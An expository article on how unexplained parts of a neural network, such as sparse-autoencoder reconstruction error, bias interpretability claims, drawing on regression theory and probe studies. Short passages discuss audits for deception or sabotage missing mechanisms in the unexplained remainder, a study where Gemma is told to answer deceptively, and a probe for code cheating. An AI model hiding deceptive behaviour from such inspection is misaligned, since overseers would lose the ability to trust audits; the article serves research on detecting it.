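# Whether interpretability claims hold when part of the neural network stays unexplained

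## The explained part, the remainder and what a robust claim is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, based on their weights and internal states. Most current work concerns large language models. The field's methods explain only part of what a network does. Researchers still use these partial explanations to make claims about the network, such as that a model recognises a dangerous request, that a certain internal signal makes it refuse, or that a few components carry out a whole task. Whether such a claim holds depends partly on what remains unexplained. Statisticians have a mature theory of this kind of dependence, because economists and epidemiologists have long had to estimate one effect among many things they do not understand. Researchers have barely begun to apply that theory to the internals of language models.

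### What gets named and what is left over

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes the computation as a running sum. At every layer, the model adds the output of an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and then the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. The vector at a given point is called an activation. In the GPT-2 model that Ladner and Althoff study, it has 768 entries, which are hard to interpret one by one because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

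The usual explanation is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and the network gives it a direction in the space of activations, so that the vector moves further along that direction the more strongly the property applies. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation as a weighted sum of such directions and add a residual for structure or noise that the sum misses. In the notation used from here on,

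$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i + e,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $d_i$ the direction of a named feature, $z_i$ its strength on this input, and $e$ whatever is left. The sum is the explained part.

When the directions aren't known in advance, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network, to find candidates. Its encoder turns $h$ into a long list of strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies them by a learned dictionary of directions $D$ and adds a constant $b$. Training rewards an accurate copy of $h$ and penalises the use of many features at once. People or other language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The copy is never exact, and the difference $e = h - (b + Dz)$ is the reconstruction error. The unexplained variance is this error's share of the activations' variance. A transcoder applies the same idea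 to a computation by learning to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. The transcoder's reconstruction error is the part of the true output that it fails to predict.

Reconstruction errors from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can greatly reduce a model's performance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 and ran the model on the SAE's reconstructions. The model then performed like one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

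The remainder includes more than $e$. An interpretation that cites five SAE features leaves out all the others, as well as every layer and attention head that nobody examined. In one respect, the remainder is easier to deal with than economists' hidden variables, because anyone who has the weights can compute $e$ exactly for any input. But we lack an account of what $e$ encodes and what the later layers do with it.

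A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen property from activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse. It detects correlation, and the network may not use the information it finds. To test whether the network does, researchers intervene by changing an activation mid-computation and observing the output. Deleting a component is called ablation, adding a multiple of a direction is steering, and copying in a value from a run on another prompt is patching. For example, suppose a researcher patches activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched component carried information that differs between the two prompts. A circuit is a subset of components and connections proposed to produce one behaviour.

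### Three kinds of claim

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a network's insides on six levels, from statistical presence up to an account that predicts results it was not fitted to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by whether they concern correlations, the effects of interventions, or what would have happened on one particular input. A coarser sorting is enough for the problem of the remainder: a feature is present, a feature changes the output by a certain amount, or nothing else matters for this behaviour.

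A claim that information is present in a layer can hold even when much of the layer's activation is unexplained. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations on text it has never seen, Joshi and colleagues allow the conclusion that refusal is decodable from that layer, whichever part of $h$ the probe relied on. Claiming that one particular feature carries the information requires more evidence, because a readout of that feature may be picking up a part of $e$ that correlates with it. Showing that information is absent is harder still. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. The best linear readout recovers exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a readout with one simple nonlinearity recovers nearly all of it once they are rare enough. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore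 weak evidence of absence, and an inactive SAE feature is no better, since the information may be in other features or in the error.

An effect claim gives the size of a feature's effect, such as how much the log-odds of refusal rise when the feature increases by one unit. Such a claim can hold even if the remainder is large and poorly understood, provided that the remainder stays fixed while the feature changes and that the feature's effect does not depend on it. If the effect does depend on the remainder, the number is an average over the remainders that the test prompts produced, and other prompts may give a different number. An effect claim also has to specify what the remainder does during the change, because holding the rest of a layer fixed and letting it respond are different experiments with different results.

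The exhaustive claim, that nothing else matters, is usually implicit in a definite article, as in "*the* refusal circuit". If patching a set of components changes the behaviour, then intervening there is sufficient to shift the output on average. As Joshi and colleagues point out, this does not establish that the set is necessary or unique, because other pathways may do the same job. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists assumptions that patching studies tend to leave unstated, including two about the remainder: that the chosen components account for all causal pathways, and that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. Ablation can instead understate a component's role, because a network with redundant pathways may behave the same after losing a component that it normally uses, as Lamsiyah,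 Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. Researchers compute completeness scores for circuits, but according to Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, the field has no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete.

Papers often shift from one kind of claim to another. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half can be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. To judge this, they assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels of causal strength, so the figure partly measures loose vocabulary, which is also how they interpret it.

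### Target, nuisance and four ways to go wrong

Statisticians use "target" for the quantity a claim is about. A "nuisance" is anything they must estimate or assume to learn the target, but which is not of interest in itself. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a study of MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The target is how much faster a job gets filled when the pay goes up. Jobs also differ in type and difficulty, which affects both the pay and the waiting time. The nuisance is the unknown function that links those differences to waiting time. In a network, the target might be the effect of a "dangerous request" feature on refusal. The nuisance is then mostly the remainder, meaning how $e$ and the unnamed features affect refusal and how they vary with the "dangerous request" feature.

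The simplest way the remainder can bias an estimate is by being left out of the analysis. If prompts that activate the feature also tend to add something else to $e$ that pushes towards refusal, an analyst who compares prompts with and without the feature will attribute both effects to the feature. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and adding more prompts of the same kind does not remove it.

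The analyst may also include the remainder but model it wrongly. Some estimation error is unavoidable with finite data, but it shrinks as the data grow. Misspecification is worse because the chosen model cannot match the truth however much data there is, as when one fits a straight line to a curve. Modeling $e$ as random noise is doubtful, since Sharkey and colleagues cite findings that much of the direction and size of $e$ can be predicted linearly from the activation.

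The remainder can also leak into the measurement of the feature itself. Suppose one reads off feature $i$ by projecting the activation onto a direction $v$. Shi and colleagues split the reading into

$$v \cdot h = (v \cdot d_i)\,z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v \cdot d_j)\,z_j + v \cdot e.$$

The first term is the signal, the sum is cross-talk from other named features, and the last term is the remainder's contribution. As an example of cross-talk, consider three unit-length directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is active, at strength 1, projecting onto the first direction gives −0.5 even though the first feature is absent. One can calculate this cross-talk when the directions are known. Known directions don't explain the term $v \cdot e$ in this way, and if it rises and falls with the feature, averaging over many inputs will not remove it. SAEs can have the same problem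 because the encoder receives all of $h$, including the part the decoder fails to reconstruct.

Finally, the experiment may change the remainder as well as the feature. A researcher who edits a feature and feeds the model the SAE's edited reconstruction has also deleted the remainder, $e$, so the change in output combines the effect of the edit with the damage from the deletion. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose adding the original $e$ back so that only the feature changes.

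They also describe a subtler case, from Makelov and colleagues, which can be reproduced with two coordinates. The first coordinate tracks a concept, as +1 or −1, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on all ordinary text, but later layers would respond if it changed. Patching the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a +1 prompt into a −1 prompt changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the patch uses a difference in the first coordinate to change the second. This can make it look, wrongly, as though the network keeps and uses the concept along the diagonal. How often this happens in real patching experiments is disputed; Sharkey and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues contest the finding.

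### Two strengths of robustness

To say that a claim is robust to the remainder, we first need to define "robust" exactly, and two definitions are in common use. In what follows, $\eta$ is an assumed version of the nuisance, $\eta_0$ is the true one, and $\theta(\eta)$ is the value we would get for the target if we used $\eta$ and had unlimited data.

In the weaker sense, the target does not change to first order when the remainder is slightly wrong. Formally,

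$$\left.\frac{d}{dr}\,\theta\big(\eta_0 + r(\eta - \eta_0)\big)\right|_{r=0} = 0$$

for every $\eta$ under consideration. In practical terms, an error of size 0.1 in the nuisance would ordinarily shift the target by something of the order of 0.1, and under this condition by something of the order of 0.01. An estimating procedure with the property is Neyman orthogonal, in the terminology of *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), the paper that turned the idea into a general recipe for use with machine learning. The guarantee is local. It helps when the model of the remainder is close to the truth and getting closer, and it promises nothing about a misspecified model that settles a long way off. Ahrens and colleagues add that no estimation method can stand in for the assumptions that tie the data to the target in the first place.

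In the stronger sense, the target stays within a stated range whatever the remainder is. One names a set $\mathcal{H}$ of possible remainders and shows that

$$a \le \theta(\eta) \le b \quad \text{for every } \eta \in \mathcal{H}.$$

This approach doesn't require an estimate of the remainder, but it usually gives a wide range. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains every imaginable remainder, the range may be too wide to be useful, so most of the work is finding a defensible restriction on the remainder.

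Ladner and Althoff certify a restriction of this type. They construct a continuous set containing all the activations that synonym swaps in a sentence could produce, and prove that no entry of the reconstruction error exceeds a number $\delta$ anywhere in the set. For an SAE on layer 1 of GPT-2 they get $\delta$ below 1, which is about as much as the swaps shift the activations, and the bounds worsen in later layers. This limits the size of the remainder, but limiting its effect on the output would also require knowing how sensitive the later layers can be to an error of that size.

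Neither sense of robustness implies the other. If an error of $r$ in the remainder shifts the target by $r^2$, the target passes the first-order test, but it is off by 9 when $r$ is 3. A target that shifts by $0.2r$ fails that test, yet it stays within 0.2 of the truth if $r$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$. An analysis can also combine the two senses. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) does this for treatments that spill over from one person to another, where the analyst's summary of who affects whom may be wrong. It derives a range for the outcome that allows for this error, then estimates both ends of the range with an orthogonal method.

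Either sort of robustness can help an effect claim. The weaker sort is little help to an exhaustive claim, because saying that nothing else matters is a claim about the remainder itself. Only a bound on the remainder's influence or a direct test of the remainder will support an exhaustive claim.

One hope for interpretability is that auditors could inspect a model for deception or sabotage before anyone deploys it. An auditor who reports that there is no such mechanism is making an exhaustive claim, but the unexplained part of the network may contain one. Sharkey and colleagues describe a mild version of this problem that has already occurred. SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. An auditor with only the pretraining SAEs could have searched the dictionary for a refusal mechanism,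 found nothing, and wrongly concluded that the model had none.

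## How leaving out the remainder biases an estimate

Suppose a researcher records, for each of many prompts, the strength of a "dangerous request" feature and the log-odds that the model refuses. The obvious estimate of the feature's effect is the slope of a straight line fitted to these points. A short calculation gives the omitted-variable bias in that slope.

### The omitted-variable formula

The same problem arises in medicine whenever doctors choose who gets a treatment. *An Introduction to Causal Modelling* (Baishya and Srinivasan, 2025) works through a small heart transplant trial in which the operation made no difference. Two thirds of the critically ill patients died whether or not they had a transplant, as did a quarter of the stable patients. But critically ill patients were more likely to get a transplant, so the operation looks harmful when the two groups are combined, with 7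 of the 13 patients who got a new heart dying, against 3 of the 7 who did not.

For a network, let $D$ be the strength of one feature (from here on $D$ no longer stands for an SAE's dictionary), $U$ the part of the remainder that affects the output, and $Y$ the output. Treat $U$ as a single number for now, and suppose that

$$Y = \beta D + \gamma U.$$

The target is $\beta$, the change in $Y$ when $D$ rises by one unit and $U$ stays put. A regression of $Y$ on $D$ alone has slope $\mathrm{Cov}(D,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(D)$. Substituting the expression for $Y$ gives

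$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D,\ \beta D + \gamma U)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D,U)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} = \beta + \gamma\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the slope from regressing $U$ on $D$. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls the regression without $U$ the short regression and the one with $U$ the long regression. The short slope equals the true slope plus the effect of the omitted part times that part's slope on the feature. The bias disappears only if $U$ has no effect on the output or no linear relation to the feature.

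Suppose $D$ and $U$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and $Y = D + 0.5U$. The true effect of $D$ is 1, but regressing $Y$ on $D$ alone gives $1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.3$, which is 30% too high. The variance of $Y$ is $1 + 0.25 + 2(0.5)(0.6) = 1.85$, so the fit still looks excellent, with $D$ accounting for $1.3^2/1.85 \approx 91\%$ of the variance.

The same data are compatible with $D$ having no effect at all, so the unexplained 9% is not even a rough margin of error on the effect. Suppose that $Y = 1.36U$, so that $D$ does nothing, and that $D$ and $U$ have correlation 0.956. The variances of $D$ and $Y$ and their covariance are then the same as before (up to rounding), so the short regression again gives 1.3 and explains 91% of the variance. If the variables are normally distributed, no amount of data on $D$ and $Y$ alone can distinguish the two cases. Bounds on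 omitted-variable bias therefore require assumptions about how strongly $U$ can be related to $D$ and to $Y$.

The slope of 1.3 is still the best one for predicting $Y$ from $D$, as long as the prompts resemble those in the data. On prompts where $D$ and $U$ are uncorrelated, the best slope is 1, and where their correlation is −0.6, it is 0.7. The slope of 1.3 also overstates the effect of changing the feature, because $Y$ rises by only 1 if a researcher raises $D$ by one unit and leaves $U$ alone. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* uses a model of drink purchases that has no weather data to illustrate the general problem. People like cold drinks on warm days, so a recorded variable that happens to track temperature will appear to predict a taste for cold drinks.

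All of this assumes that $U$ does not respond to $D$. If $U$ is in a later layer and rises by 0.6 whenever $D$ rises by 1, then 1.3 is the correct total effect of $D$, and 1 is the part that does not pass through $U$. The regression gives the same output in both cases, so the researcher has to know the order of the computation to tell whether 1.3 is the total effect of $D$ or a biased estimate of it.

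### Regressing residuals on residuals

If the researcher can record $U$, they can correct the bias by running the long regression. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem breaks this regression into simpler steps. The researcher first regresses $D$ on $U$ and keeps the residual $\tilde D$, the part of the feature that $U$ does not predict. They then regress the output on $U$ and keep the residual $\tilde Y$. The slope from regressing $\tilde Y$ on $\tilde D$ equals the slope on $D$ in the long regression.

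The proof takes a few lines. Write the long regression as $Y = bD + cU + r$, where $r$ is uncorrelated with both $D$ and $U$ by construction. Now subtract from each term its best linear prediction from $U$. The term $cU$ vanishes, because $U$ predicts itself perfectly, and $r$ stays as it was. This leaves

$$\tilde Y = b\tilde D + r,$$

and since $r$ is uncorrelated with $\tilde D$, the slope of $\tilde Y$ on $\tilde D$ is $b$.

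In the example, $\tilde D = D - 0.6U$. The slope of $Y$ on $U$ is $0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1$, so $\tilde Y = D + 0.5U - 1.1U = D - 0.6U$. The two residuals are the same, so the slope of $\tilde Y$ on $\tilde D$ is exactly 1.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that taking the residual of the feature is crucial, while doing so for the output is optional. Regressing the raw $Y$ on $\tilde D$ also gives $0.64/0.64 = 1$. Regressing $\tilde Y$ on the raw $D$ instead gives 0.64, and this error is larger than the one from ignoring $U$ altogether.

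The long slope equals the effect of $D$ at fixed $U$ here because $Y$ is linear in both variables and nothing else is missing. *Linear Model and Extensions* warns against taking the common phrase "holding $U$ constant" literally, because the algebra doesn't hold any variable constant. If the feature's effect varies between prompts, even a correct adjustment can give a misleading average. *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (Ding, 2020) works this out for a feature that is either on or off and prompts that fall into groups. The regression weights each group's effect by the group's share of the data times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the feature is on in that group. Suppose two groups are equally common. The feature is on half the time in the first group, with an effect of 2, and 5% of the time in the second, with no effect. The average effect over all prompts is 1, but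 the regression gives 1.68 because most of the variation in the feature comes from the first group.

### A badly measured feature

So far the researcher has known $D$ exactly. In practice what is available is a reading of the feature, such as an SAE's strength or a classifier's score. Let the reading be $M = D + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 0.25 and is unrelated to everything else, and set $U$ aside for a moment, so that $Y = \beta D$. The covariance of $M$ and $Y$ is still $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(D)$, but the reading varies more than the feature does, so the slope becomes

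$$\beta \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})} = \beta \times \frac{1}{1.25} = 0.8\beta.$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. The noise spreads the points out sideways without moving them up or down, and the fitted line gets flatter.

When $U$ affects the outcome again, so that $Y = D + 0.5U$, the short regression on the noisy reading gives $1.3 \times 0.8 = 1.04$. This is 4% above the true effect, but it is that close only because omitting $U$ raises the estimate by about as much as the noise lowers it. At a noise variance of 0.30 the two biases would cancel exactly, and with more noise the estimate would be too low. A researcher who checked the method on a case with a known answer could see 1.04, conclude that it works, and then apply it to a feature where the biases don't cancel.

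Fixing only one of the two faults makes the estimate worse. If the researcher adds $U$ to the regression but keeps the noisy reading, the slope falls to $0.64/(0.64 + 0.25) = 0.72$. Adjusting for $U$ removes 36% of the feature's real variation and none of the noise, so noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. Explained variance also doesn't indicate which slope is more accurate. The short regression explains 91% of the variance of $Y$ with the exact feature and 73% with the noisy reading, but the noisy reading gives a slope much closer to the truth.

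Measurement error in a network can come from the remainder instead of independent noise, as when a reading is $M = D + cU$. The long regression then recovers the right slope, because the part of $M$ that $U$ does not predict is again $D - 0.6U$, whatever $c$ is. This is encouraging for SAEs, because researchers can add the reconstruction error to the regression. But the result requires $M$ to depend linearly on $U$, and the reconstruction error is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries that may affect the output nonlinearly.

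*Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (Mosaffa, Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) examines whether news outlets prefer smiling photographs of politicians they favour. Social scientists usually study this by running a smile detector on each photograph and analysing its score, which ignores everything else in the picture and inherits the detector's mistakes. The paper instead uses a generative model to make versions of the same picture with and without a smile, and measures how the change affects another model's prediction of which outlet published it. Interpretability experiments that set a feature directly inside a network follow similar reasoning.

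### What a probe's weights mean

A linear probe also runs a regression, but in the other direction, predicting a concept from all the coordinates of an activation at once. Its weights don't reliably show where the network stores the concept or what the network uses to produce its behaviour, though people often interpret them in these ways.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the problem for classifiers trained on brain recordings. In a simple case with two sensors, the first picks up a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and the second picks up only the heartbeat, $x_2 = d$. The best way to recover the signal is to compute $x_1 - x_2$. This classifier gives both sensors weights of equal size, although the second contains no brain signal and is used only to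 cancel the interference.

A classifier can even give the larger weight to a sensor with no signal. In their second example, two experimental conditions have different averages on sensor 1 and the same average on sensor 2, but the noise on the two sensors is negatively correlated. The optimal classifier gives sensor 2 twice the weight of sensor 1. Its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for sensor 1 alone and 0.04 for sensor 2.

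For a probe with weights $w$ and output $\hat s = w \cdot x$, Haufe and colleagues propose looking instead at the activation pattern

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Each entry of $a$ is the slope from regressing one input on the probe's output. In the heartbeat example the pattern is (1, 0) if the heartbeat is unrelated to the signal, which correctly leaves out the second sensor. They tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors and a strong distractor. The weights of an ordinary logistic classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal, and penalties that kept the weights small or sparse raised this to 0.76 at best. The transformed patterns all reached at least 0.96.

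The gap is at least as large in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each probe predicted whether an activation from a step-by-step solution would produce the right answer when patched into a run where the model had to answer immediately. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its activation pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen (1 means the same direction). The pattern was nearly identical to the difference between the average activations of the two classes (0.99). This match is expected because, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) shows, multiplying a standard linear discriminant's weights by the covariance matrix gives exactly the difference in class averages.

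Each entry in the pattern comes from a short regression, so omitted variables affect the pattern too. Haufe and colleagues note that if two processes in the brain tend to occur together, the pattern for one will also include sensors that measure only the other. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) also criticizes the transformed weights for depending on the original ones only through the classifier's predictions. Two probes that work differently but give the same predictions on the data will therefore have the same pattern. The pattern describes how the data vary with the probe's output, but it doesn't show how the network's later layers use the activation.

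### Testing whether the network uses what the probe detects

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this for a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 20, first by the alignment between each feature's direction and the probe's weight vector, and then by the gradient of the answer, which is how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" shifts per small change in the feature.

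The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. The overlap in the top 200 was well above the 2 or so expected by chance, but the rank correlation was just 0.10. The researchers then deleted sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped. They deleted features by subtracting their contributions from the activation, which leaves the reconstruction error in place.

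| Features deleted (16 in each set) | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's own output |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by a mask trained to reproduce the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Deleting the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as deleting the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. All the outputs were still valid answers, so the flips did not come from a broken model. Random features are a weak comparison because nearly all SAE features are inactive on any given prompt, and deleting an inactive feature does nothing. The advantage of the shared features shrank when the team chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. On the test half, deleting shared features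 flipped 12.2% of answers, while deleting an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%.

The first row of the table supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. The mask was a set of weights on the SAE features, trained to reproduce the probe's output from as few features as possible. Its training didn't use the model's answers, yet the features selected this way were the most influential of all. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the model. Ranking features by alignment alone failed because it ignores whether a feature is ever active. The influential features seem to push the model towards saying "True" whether or not the statement is true, so they don't control honesty. In one run, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The main experiment also covers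 only one model, layer and SAE.

Tiwari and colleagues report two further results that bear more directly on the remainder. They trained a second truth probe by logistic regression, and its training accuracy stayed at 98% or above however strongly they penalised large weights, but the features it relied on changed. The top 30 features of the unpenalised probe and the most heavily penalised one had an overlap of only 0.07 (shared features as a fraction of all features on either list). Probes that are about equally accurate can therefore lead to quite different explanations of the same network.

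The second result concerns a probe for cheating on programming tasks, applied to Qwen3-8B. The SAE's reconstruction kept 26% of the gap between the probe's outputs on honest and cheating code, and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error. Deleting the 50 SAE features that best reproduced the probe changed 32.7% of its predictions on reconstructed activations, but only 2.1% of its predictions on the real ones. An analysis of the SAE's features alone would have looked successful while explaining only a small part of the probe's signal.

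### Can a deterministic network have confounding?

One objection is that confounding cannot bias an estimate made on a neural network. Confounding is a worry in medicine because patients differ in ways that nobody recorded. In a network, the prompt and the weights determine every activation, and anyone who has both can compute it. On this view, there is no randomness or hidden variable to confound the estimate.

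But the omitted-variable formula does not require randomness. In the running example $Y$ is exactly $D + 0.5U$, with no noise term, and the short regression still gives 1.3. Ten prompts are enough to show it:

| Number of prompts | $D$ | $U$ | $Y = D + 0.5U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

The average output is 1.3 when $D$ is 1 and −1.3 when $D$ is −1, so the slope is 1.3. Among prompts with the same $U$, moving $D$ from −1 to 1 raises $Y$ by 2, a slope of 1. Running the ten prompts again would give the same numbers. Ding similarly observes that the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell identity is a fact of linear algebra and needs no assumptions about probability. The bias requires only that two parts of the network's state are correlated across the prompts in the dataset and that the omitted part affects the output.

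The objection is stronger on terminology. Baishya and Srinivasan define a confounder as something that influences both the treatment and the outcome and does not lie on the path between them. Two features in the same layer do not influence each other, so $U$ need not meet this definition. The prompt does meet it, because it determines $D$ and also affects $Y$ through $U$. For example, a prompt about explosives may activate a "dangerous request" feature and, separately, something unnamed that responds to the word "bomb", and both may make refusal more likely.

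Determinism lets researchers rerun the same prompt with $D$ set to a new value and $U$ left alone, an option doctors lack. But it can cause a problem when researchers estimate the effect from recorded activations and control for the whole activation $h$. An SAE computes $D$ from $h$, so a regression flexible enough to reproduce the encoder will predict $D$ perfectly. The residual $\tilde D$ is then zero for every prompt, and the slope is zero divided by zero. Researchers therefore have to control for enough of the remainder to remove the bias, while leaving out enough that the feature still varies.

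## What has been found in the reconstruction error

If the reconstruction error $e$ were random noise, unrelated to any feature, leaving it out would do little harm to an effect estimate. Since 2024, several teams have checked whether it behaves like noise.

### Comparing the error with random noise

Wes Gurnee ran the best-known early test in 2024, on GPT-2 small. Gurnee replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and separately with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. For each replacement, he measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The reconstructions moved the predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as far as the random points did. Because both errors had the same length, the SAE's errors, which Gurnee called pathological,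 seemed to lie in directions to which the model's predictions are unusually sensitive.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that the random points were too weak a comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A random direction spreads evenly over all of them, so much of the change goes where real activations vary little. They replaced the random points with two more realistic directions: the difference between two real activations taken from other text, and the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Neither direction subtracts the original activation. An earlier baseline did, and that subtraction alone made it more disruptive.

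Most of the gap Gurnee reported disappeared with these comparisons. At layer 6, the SAE error changed the predictions about as much as a realistic change of the same length. The two effects were less similar at some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not resolve this difference.

The error is therefore not unusually damaging for its length, but a realistic change of that length also does real damage. Length is a poor guide to how much an error affects the output. Some SAEs are trained end to end, which means that training rewards them for preserving the model's predictions. Their errors are long, yet moving the activation along them barely affected the output until the change reached a length of about 50, after which the effect rose steeply. For comparison, two activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. None of these tests addresses omitted-variable bias directly, because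 they measure the average change in predictions rather than whether the error rises and falls with a particular feature.

### How much of the error is linear

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error vector using published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted a linear map on 150,000 of them to predict the error $e$ from the activation $h$, and tested it on the rest. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, which they summarize as about half. The error's squared length was easier to predict, and a linear probe usually explained 70% to 95% of its variance.

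Some of this predictability is automatic, because $h$ contains $e$. Suppose the coordinates of an activation are independent with variance 1, and an SAE reproduces each of them with an error of variance 0.2 that is uncorrelated with the reconstruction. Regressing a coordinate's error on the coordinate gives

$$R^2 = \frac{0.2^2}{0.2 \times 1} = 0.2.$$

Suppose that another SAE copies 80% of the coordinates perfectly and ignores the others. Its unexplained variance is also 20%, but a linear map predicts its error perfectly, because the error consists of the ignored coordinates. High linear predictability therefore suggests that an SAE misses whole directions, and Engels and colleagues interpret their result this way. They also checked whether the map merely corrects reconstructions for being about 10% too short. If it did, the predicted error would point the same way as $h$, with a cosine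 similarity near 1, but the similarity was around 0.5.

The linear map splits each activation into

$$h = \hat h + Bh + n,$$

where $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction, $Bh$ the linearly predicted error and $n$ the nonlinear error. For an SAE with 16,000 features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linear and nonlinear errors were about the same size. The team then compared SAEs of increasing width, all with about 60 features active at a time. Total unexplained variance fell as the SAEs got wider, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. A curve fitted to the total flattens out above the nonlinear part, which gives a division into three:

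| Part of the error | How Engels and colleagues estimate it | Expected change as SAEs get wider |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Current unexplained variance minus the level where the fitted curve flattens | Shrinks towards zero |
| Lasting linear error | The level where the curve flattens minus the nonlinear error | Stays |
| Nonlinear error | Variance that the SAE and the linear map together fail to explain | Stays |

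The last column extrapolates beyond any SAE tested. As SAE width increased, the nonlinear error stayed flat only in the middle layers and fell somewhat in the other layers examined. The same pattern held for individual tokens. Tokens with a large error under a small SAE usually had a large error under a wider one too, and most of the improvement came from the linear part of the error.

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" suggests that the linear part of an SAE's reconstruction error, meaning the part that a linear function of the activation can predict, contains features the SAE has not learned, plus a dense component of the activation that no short list of features can capture. The nonlinear part would mostly be mistakes the SAE introduces when it estimates features it has learned. To test this on data with known answers, the paper treats an SAE's own reconstructions as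 activations, since these are sums of a few known features. It removes some features from the dictionary, adds noise to the inputs to imitate a dense component, and adds noise to the outputs to imitate the SAE's mistakes. The estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimate of the mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. The method did not work on data built from random directions, so it depends on real features being arranged like SAE features, which nobody can check directly.

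Other experiments also found differences between the linear and nonlinear error. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These gaps are small, and even the linear error was hard to express as a few features. The nonlinear error still matters to the model's performance. Adding either part back to the reconstruction restored performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

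A better encoder might reduce the SAE's error. Inference-time optimisation keeps the SAE's dictionary but chooses the active features for each activation by a greedy, step-by-step search instead of a single pass through the encoder. With the same number of active features, this reduced total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The encoder's choice of features therefore seems to account for little of the nonlinear error, though the search may have missed better combinations. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network did somewhat better, predicting 4–14% of the nonlinear error.

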